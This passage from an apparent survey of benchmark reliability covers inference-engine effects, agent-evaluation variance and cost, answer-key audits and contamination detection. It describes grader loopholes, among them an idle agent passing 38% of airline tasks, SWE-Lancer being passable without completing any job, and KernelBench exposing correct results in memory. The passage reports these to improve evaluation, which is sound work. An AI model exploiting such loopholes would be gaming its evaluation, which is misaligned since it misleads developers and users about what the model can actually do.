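Different text often leads to the same final answer, so scores change less than the text does. The changes in score also have no consistent direction. On GPQA, turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so these shifts amount to seven questions and one question. On GSM8K, which is almost seven times as long, the same change never moved a score by more than 1.1 points. This is roughly what one would expect if rounding flips answers more or less at random, because random flips tend to cancel out over a long test. Adding questions does not reduce the error from a bad default,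 because that error pushes answers in one direction.

### How much is the engine's fault?

People who run a model with an engine's default settings get several differences at once. Masoudian and colleagues tried to separate them. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using vLLM, Ollama and three ways of running transformers. For each pair of model and benchmark they measured the variance of the scores across the five options, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged over the pairs. They did this four times with progressively looser settings:

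| Settings | Variance between engines | Share of the final figure added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, everything matched | 0.00074 | 39% |
| Random sampling, everything matched | 0.00112 | 20% |
| Each engine's defaults, except for a shared length limit | 0.00118 | 3% |
| All defaults | 0.00190 | 38% |

The 39% is a share of the variance between engines, not of all the variation in benchmark scores. Masoudian and colleagues caution that the steps can interact, so adding them in another order could change the shares. In the last row, letting each engine use its default length limit added almost as much variance as the engines' structural differences. vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit, so an open-ended answer could be cut off on one engine and run to a full page on another.

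The effect also depended heavily on the model. With greedy decoding, no option moved the Gemma model's scores by more than 1 point on average, while Ollama moved the Llama model's scores by 5.5 points. The Qwen model's scores shifted by 2.5 points on vLLM. The researchers attributed this shift to vLLM's arithmetic by ruling out other causes, but unlike Pape and colleagues, they did not test their explanation by switching off individual features. They used separately converted weights for Ollama, which could account for some of the difference in its scores.

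Both studies used fairly small open models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the leading closed models because only the companies that own those models can run them on a different engine.

### Rerunning published results

To see what goes wrong in practice, Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, whose makers publish the individual answers as well as the scores. They ran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones item by item. They matched items using a code computed from the full prompt and the correct answer.

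The items matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two product listings describe the same thing. Both sets had 1,000 items, numbered identically, but not one item was the same. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and draws from it with a fixed random seed. A newer version of the software that handles the table had ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. When the researchers went back to the older versions, they got the official items again. If they had matched the items by number, they would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

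The largest disagreement on matching items involved Pythia on a test of reasoning in plain language. The official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the local ones contained text and sometimes earned marks. In the official run, the model began each answer with a line break. The test's settings treated a line break as the end of the answer, so HELM deleted everything after it, which made Pythia look unable to do the task at all. The official run had apparently gone through a hosted service, Together.ai, while the local one used transformers.

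On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for all three models. The disagreements came from random sampling, since the test runs at a temperature of 1. If an item has a probability p of being marked correct, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can both succeed or both fail. With p = 0.04 on every item, this gives 92.3%, so two runs can agree this often simply because both fail almost every item. The official records also kept only one answer per question, while the local records kept five.

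Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspected that the serving software caused them but could not confirm this because the official records were not detailed enough.

Hosted services make this kind of investigation harder, because the provider chooses the engine and can change it at any time or withdraw the model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used a commercial service to test eight open models on a task that involved listing the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar sent each request several times and measured how much the lists overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Within ten weeks the provider had retired four of the eight models, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. Pape and colleagues advise evaluators who use hosted models to record the provider,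 the date and every setting, and to treat the result as valid only for that time.

### The case for rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt acknowledges that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. But the order of the models usually does, and Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, a score that is 10 points too low does little harm if every other score is too low as well.

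The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period and gave human labellers the same instructions. Every model's accuracy fell, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, which is about as much as the field had gained in five years, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third place, nearly tied with the new leader. AlexNet, the model that had started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

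A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

An upward-sloping line preserves the models' ranking, and because the slope is slightly above 1, better models lost a little less accuracy. This is evidence against researchers having tuned their models to the old test images, since the newest models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new test. When they used only the easiest photographs they had collected, the scores returned almost exactly to their old levels.

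In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset to match ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but otherwise to be as different from it as possible. It uses different categories, and a program chose the images from the web by their captions, with no human checking the labels. They trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new data, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy fell to roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. On both datasets, the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as the worst.

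This is impressive, but the nine designs were milestones from a decade of rapid progress, so the gaps between them were large, and large gaps are easier to preserve than small ones. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older datasets. They also warn against extending their result to scores used as measures of a model's capabilities.

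Hardt sees two further obstacles for language models, one of which is unequal preparation. ImageNet models all trained on the same images, whereas language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, and some have seen far more material that resembles the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this view. Models ranked quite differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings agreed much better after every model had adapted to the task.

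The other obstacle is that many rankings combine several tasks. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks out of three, and the ranking averages their places. X leads with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models join the ranking. They come last on the two tasks X won, but finish between Y and X on the third. X drops from second to fourth place on that task, which raises its average to 2 and puts Y in the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the top models in this way.

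### Rankings across engines

The engine experiment tests Hardt's claim on language models. The five models ranked in the same order as on the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of five engines and four benchmarks. Even Ollama's low GSM8K scores did not change the ranking, because its default settings lowered the scores of the two models that already ranked lowest.

The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the order reversed. On the reference, Qwen3 4B answered 71 of the 198 questions correctly and the DeepSeek model answered 66. On LMDeploy they answered 70 and 71, so the DeepSeek model led by one question. The gap on the reference was already well within the sampling error, as the earlier statistical example showed for models A and B, which had the same totals. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy break ties as the reference does, the totals became 69 and 64 and the original order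 returned.

Nineteen out of 20 is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the models' scores were far apart. On GPQA the five models ranged from 25% to 72%, while developers often claim a new record based on a fraction of a point. The order also held because every model ran on the same engine. Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model on GSM8K by more than 5 points on all five engines and on the reference. But Llama's score on Ollama, 74.3%, is below the DeepSeek model's 78.5% on the reference, so a leaderboard that copied those two figures from different papers would put the weaker model first. Using the same software for every model doesn't guarantee a stable order either, since changing the harness swapped the ranks of LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B on MMLU.

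Small tests make rankings fragile even when the software stays the same. Sarkar resampled the prompts at random many times and ranked the eight models again each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The model originally ranked first had completed only three prompts. The ranking was reliable for identifying the worst model but not the best, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know.

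### When a ranking is enough

Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and as a certificate, which has to state a level correctly. Researchers who defend benchmarks usually have the first use in mind, while critics usually attack the second. The essay adds that a compass can also be wrong, so its direction needs evidence too.

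A ranking is enough to choose among models or methods if all of them ran under the same conditions and the gaps between their scores are clearly larger than the noise. Choosing an image classifier design in the 2010s met these conditions. When two models are a point apart on a 198-question test, the ranking is little help, and a buyer would do better to decide on price or speed.

Other decisions depend on the absolute score. To claim that a model matches human experts is to compare its score with a fixed number, and the new ImageNet test shows that a model's score can easily move by 11 points. A hospital that wants to automate a task needs to know how often the system will be wrong, and knowing that competing systems are worse helps little.

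If a developer had set a safety threshold for the rate of successful jailbreaks within the 8.9-point range that Pape and colleagues found, the same DeepSeek model would have passed on one engine and failed on another. Developers therefore have to run threshold tests on the engine and settings that users will get, and repeat them when either changes.

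## Repeated runs and costs of testing AI agents

At each step of a task, an AI agent runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next, so a small early difference can lead to an entirely different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary as a result. They tested three open coding models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. The highest and lowest of the ten scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

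Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered some of them. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero.

To repeat an agent test, evaluators also have to recreate the agent's environment, but the outside software that a task relies on can change after the benchmark's release, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software*. Results can vary even when the environment is identical. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the evaluators reset the software to the same state before every run. In an example chosen to illustrate the problem, one agent's scores on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

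The scaffold affects an agent's score, so the research group Epoch AI reports results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for pairs of model and scaffold. The score also depends on the budget, which is hard to equalise across providers. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which compares twelve agents, warns that providers' "high" effort settings use different amounts of computing. A provider's rules can also leave some tasks without scores. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of engineering work on AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 has scores for only 10 of 20 tasks because the service cut off the others with a message about the model's safety policy.

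### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, tests agents with shared software that spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000.

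The team had a language model search the logs of 1,634 runs for obstacles in the environment, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package that would not install:

| Benchmark | Share of failed attempts with an obstacle | Share of successful attempts with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web errands) | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 40% | 11% |

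Kapoor and colleagues summarise this as roughly 40% of failed tasks. The EvalEval Coalition's Hugging Face post *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) overstates it as 40% of all runs.

It is also unclear how many of these agents would have succeeded without the obstacle. The large gap on AssistantBench is partly a result of the definition used there, which required that the run had ended without an answer. The researchers checked samples of the language model's findings by hand and judged 87% to 100% correct, but those samples came from other categories. Still, a large share of failures evidently involved something other than the model's ability.

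Other errors came from the companies that serve the models. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Some agents hit a provider's limit on requests, stopped without reporting the error, and scored zero on the task.

Higher spending often did little to improve accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. However, most of these scores came from single runs, and if extra effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out this way by chance. The result is better evidence that extra effort did not reliably improve accuracy for these 2025 models than that it reduced accuracy.

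### Scaffolds

HAL's best-known cost comparison is from Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, but the two runs also used different models, so we can't tell how much of it came from each.

Batzner and colleagues made cleaner comparisons by holding the model fixed. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code cost less than the benchmark's own scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code considerably raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, so the accuracy gap between the two models depends on the scaffold.

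The largest effect is in data from Bjarnason and colleagues. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym. This gap of almost 29 points is many times the variation between repeated runs. A more elaborate scaffold doesn't guarantee a better score, but a specialised one often helps. In HAL, scaffolds built for one benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, usually at a higher cost.

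### Memory and time limits

Computing resources alone can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest level shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the loosest had no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest level to the loosest, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

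As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed had not been close to a solution. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agents could now use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With little memory, the installation fails, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use few resources, and a test with a loose limit measures something slightly different.

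The effect of resource limits depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing both the time and memory limits of Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

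Some evaluators have adapted. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, lists the processors and memory for each task and averages results over four runs. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

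An average score does not show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures help with this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Evaluators average the results over all tasks. With six successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Pass@k suits work in which a check can pick out the correct attempt, such as code that comes with tests. Pass^k suits customer service, where every customer needs the right result.

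*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The agents handle requests from a customer played by a language model. An attempt succeeds only if the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

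If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, its pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 1.9%. Its actual pass^8 was about 13 times as high, so its successes must have been concentrated in particular tasks. For instance, an agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others would average 61% and have a pass^8 of 25%. An agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks and never solved the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others. Some of the unpredictability came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from one attempt to the next.

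Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern in coding. The table compares their results, in per cent, with what equal and independent odds on every task would give:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| The same average with equal odds | 34.4 | 87.9 | 0.5 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
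| The same average with equal odds | 63.5 | 99.4 | 10.3 |

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged it over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

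Consistency stayed low for all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. Over the 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

The consistency measure counts an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore gets a worse consistency score, which may help explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Developers have since released stronger models that are dependable on at least some tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because the latest models all solved them five times out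 of five.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers have found ways to make fixed-question benchmarks much cheaper to run. According to Hugging Face, one analysis of Stanford's HELM cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change to the models' ranking. Such benchmarks contain thousands of questions, but a small share of them often accounts for most of the differences between models.

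Agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task requires a long run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. The proposal is based on item response theory. In the theory's simplest form, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.21 when p is 0.3, but only about 0.05 when p is 0.05.

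The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter (Hugging Face reports 2 to 3.5 times). Ndzomga also tested how well small sets of tasks work for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The best selection method preserved the order of 90% of pairs of agents. Predictions of the full score were less reliable, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the scaffold was familiar. A shortened test can therefore rank agents but is a poor way to measure how often an agent succeeds. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode had only four.

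Benchmarks that require training new models can hardly be shortened. The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, tests a model design by training it on every dataset at five learning rates. That takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, or 960 hours on a high-end H100 chip. Leaving out datasets would save money, but the benchmark would cover less of science.

Hugging Face collected these prices for testing one model, agent or design once:

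| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | 80 training runs | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

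### Who can afford to repeat a test

HAL relied on single runs for most of its results because repeats cost too much. Its team also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, where they expected it to cost about $20,000. Running all of HAL's evaluations eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost $76,000 for a single agent.

Eight repeats would not be too many for checking a small improvement. The scores of DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If a developer claimed that a new version of such an agent was 2 points better on the same 500 tasks, checking the claim would take (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.5²/2², or about nine, runs of each version, by the earlier formula for statistical power. A gain of 10 points would need only one run of each.

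Checking one claim is also much cheaper than filling a leaderboard. The median GAIA run in Ndzomga's data cost $140, so eight runs would cost $1,120, which many university groups could pay. Eight runs at the highest price on record would cost about $22,600. Outsiders can therefore afford to check cheap models thoroughly, but the strongest models tend to be expensive.

Prices per token often fall (OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release), but the tests are growing. HAL's logs for all 21,730 runs contain 2.5 billion tokens. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion for its Terminal-Bench 4.0 result alone, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up AI software, allows 12 to 24 hours for each of 25 tasks and reserves at least two H100 chips for that time. An agent that used all its time on every task would need at least 600 chip-hours.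 *InfraDev* (2026) notes that high costs limit both the number of tasks and who can run them. *RSIBench-Infra*, whose runs last eight hours, reports single-run results.

AI developers can pay to repeat their own tests many times, while outside evaluators often need the developers' help. OpenAI, Anthropic and two other AI companies help fund the runs on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, and OpenAI gave HAL free use of its models. Independent checks therefore depend partly on the companies being tested, although this does not show that the results are biased.

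### What shared run data can save

The EvalEval Coalition proposes that evaluators publish their complete runs in a common format so that others don't pay for the same work again. Ndzomga's study, for example, reused 242 HAL evaluations that had cost about $46,000. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the coalition's repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, although nobody would want to rerun all of it.

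Shared runs are most useful as a baseline, because someone comparing a new agent with an old one then pays only for the new agent's runs. This roughly halves the bill if the two agents cost the same to run. The old runs must have used the same tasks and limits, which Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate. A change to the tasks or resources requires new runs, a change to the grading requires only regrading the saved runs, and a change to the documentation requires neither. Version 4.0 changed the time limits, so results from version 3.0 can't serve as its baseline.

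Published logs also let outsiders find some errors without rerunning the test. HAL's team discovered from its own logs that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the test, and discarded results that had cost about $1,000. But outsiders cannot tell from logs chosen by a developer whether it ran the test eight times and published the best result, so someone else has to run the test again to check.

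Hugging Face argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined, but gives no calculation. Using every run twice would halve the cost per use, but Ndzomga's rule for shortening tests already roughly halves the cost of agent benchmarks by itself. A newly released model has no earlier runs to share, so the first outsiders to check its developer's claims must pay full price.

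## Audits of benchmark questions, answer keys and graders

Someone has to read a benchmark's questions to find errors in its answer key, because rerunning the test applies the same key again. A large benchmark has thousands of questions, and many take an expert to judge, so auditors usually start with the ones that look suspicious.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used AI models to find suspicious questions in MMLU. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one.

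One of these questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer because the purchase adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found the key wrong in 34 of the 69 disputes. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other.

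Of the disputed questions, 91% (63) had wrong keys, which measures how reliable the signal is. The error rate across all 5,406 questions is at least 1.2%, since the method finds only errors on which every model agrees. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 (40%) of them. If the method catches the same share of all wrong keys, the total would be about 158 (63/0.4), or 2.9% of the questions. Even this is probably too low, because people and models both tend to notice the most obvious errors.

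The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. Errors are very unevenly spread across subjects. Reviewers found errors in more than 57% of the virology questions they checked.

### When models share a mistake

Agreement among models is good evidence against an answer key only if the models rarely make the same mistake, but on harder tests they often do. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight candidate answers to a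 medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a harder one, MedXpertQA. Some of those answer keys may be wrong too, but probably not most of them.

When nearly all models choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the question or the key may be faulty. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the key was right for most of them. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

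An audit of a medical benchmark in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions affects the error rate. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys without seeing how any model had answered, and a second reviewer with instructions to defend the key re-examined every complaint. These are the complaints that the second reviewer upheld:

| Questions | Number | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
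| All twelve models answered wrongly | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models answered correctly (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied models. The wrong keys therefore made every model look worse than it was but did little harm to comparisons. The auditor was a language model that may share the other models' mistakes, so the researchers released the questions for clinicians to check. Human checking can overturn such suspicions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

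### Graders that reject correct code

Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key. They run the model's code against a set of tests, and the tests can be wrong too.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model's fix must pass tests it has not seen, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix, and must break nothing that worked before. Some good fixes failed these tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as a "human-validated subset" (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

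In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

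- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that gave the function another name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs and checked all of them.
- The other seven had various faults.

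The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it had either solved nearly all the other problems or passed some of the faulty ones.

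An audit that covers only failures also can't find tests that are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with incorrect fixes. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

### Passing by doing nothing

The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the grader checks that the airline's database is unchanged, but it is also unchanged if the agent does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

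Several stronger models also scored below 38% when Kapoor and colleagues ran 50 of these tasks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30%, o3 scored 20% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks, but that result is hard to interpret. The model might have passed the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes and only 8 of the other 31, or it might have done most of the real work and failed to refuse when it should have.

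Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such cases, basing it on two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The idle agent violates task validity because it passes without knowing any airline rules, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified violate outcome validity.

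The checklist turns these conditions into specific checks. Benchmark creators should clear all leftover data between tasks, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and show that each task is possible by writing a program that solves it. A grader that searches for a phrase in the answer should account for the word "not" and should not give an agent credit for listing every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, the creators should measure how often its grades match human grades. A third part of the checklist covers how to report results.

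Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. It also left the correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the checklist helped remove 33 points of overestimation. Many of these faults would have been easy to find by running an agent that does nothing, which takes very little compute.

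### Detecting contamination

OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. A solution to one of them, from the web framework Django, could pass only if it used a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This shows that the model had been trained on information about Django's history, but not necessarily on the benchmark itself.

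OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every problem. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to elicit details from each model, while a second model judged how much the answers revealed. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected problems.

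The Gemini example is more convincing than the GPT-5.2 example. Gemini had only the problem's ID, yet it reproduced the changed line of code exactly, which is very hard to explain unless it had seen the fix in training. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the login code should not query the database when the username is missing. That hint nearly gives away the fix, though the model also supplied a second condition about a missing password.

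Failure to recite a text proves much less. A model may have learned from a solution without retaining its wording, or the questioner may not have found the right prompt. Other methods have different weaknesses:

- Developers can search their training data for test questions. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations.
- A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark creators put in their files. Developers can use it to filter the files out, and a model that can complete the string has probably seen one. It does not help when somebody copies the questions without the string. SWE-bench's fixes also exist in the original projects, which never contained one.
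- Where the training data is available, researchers can compare scores on questions that closely resemble it with scores on questions that do not. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older programming benchmarks. Part of such a gap may arise because common problems are also easier.
- Researchers can write new questions, as they did for GSM8K, or use problems published after the model's training. A lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder, as happened with ImageNet. A model that has practised on many close variants may show no drop at all.

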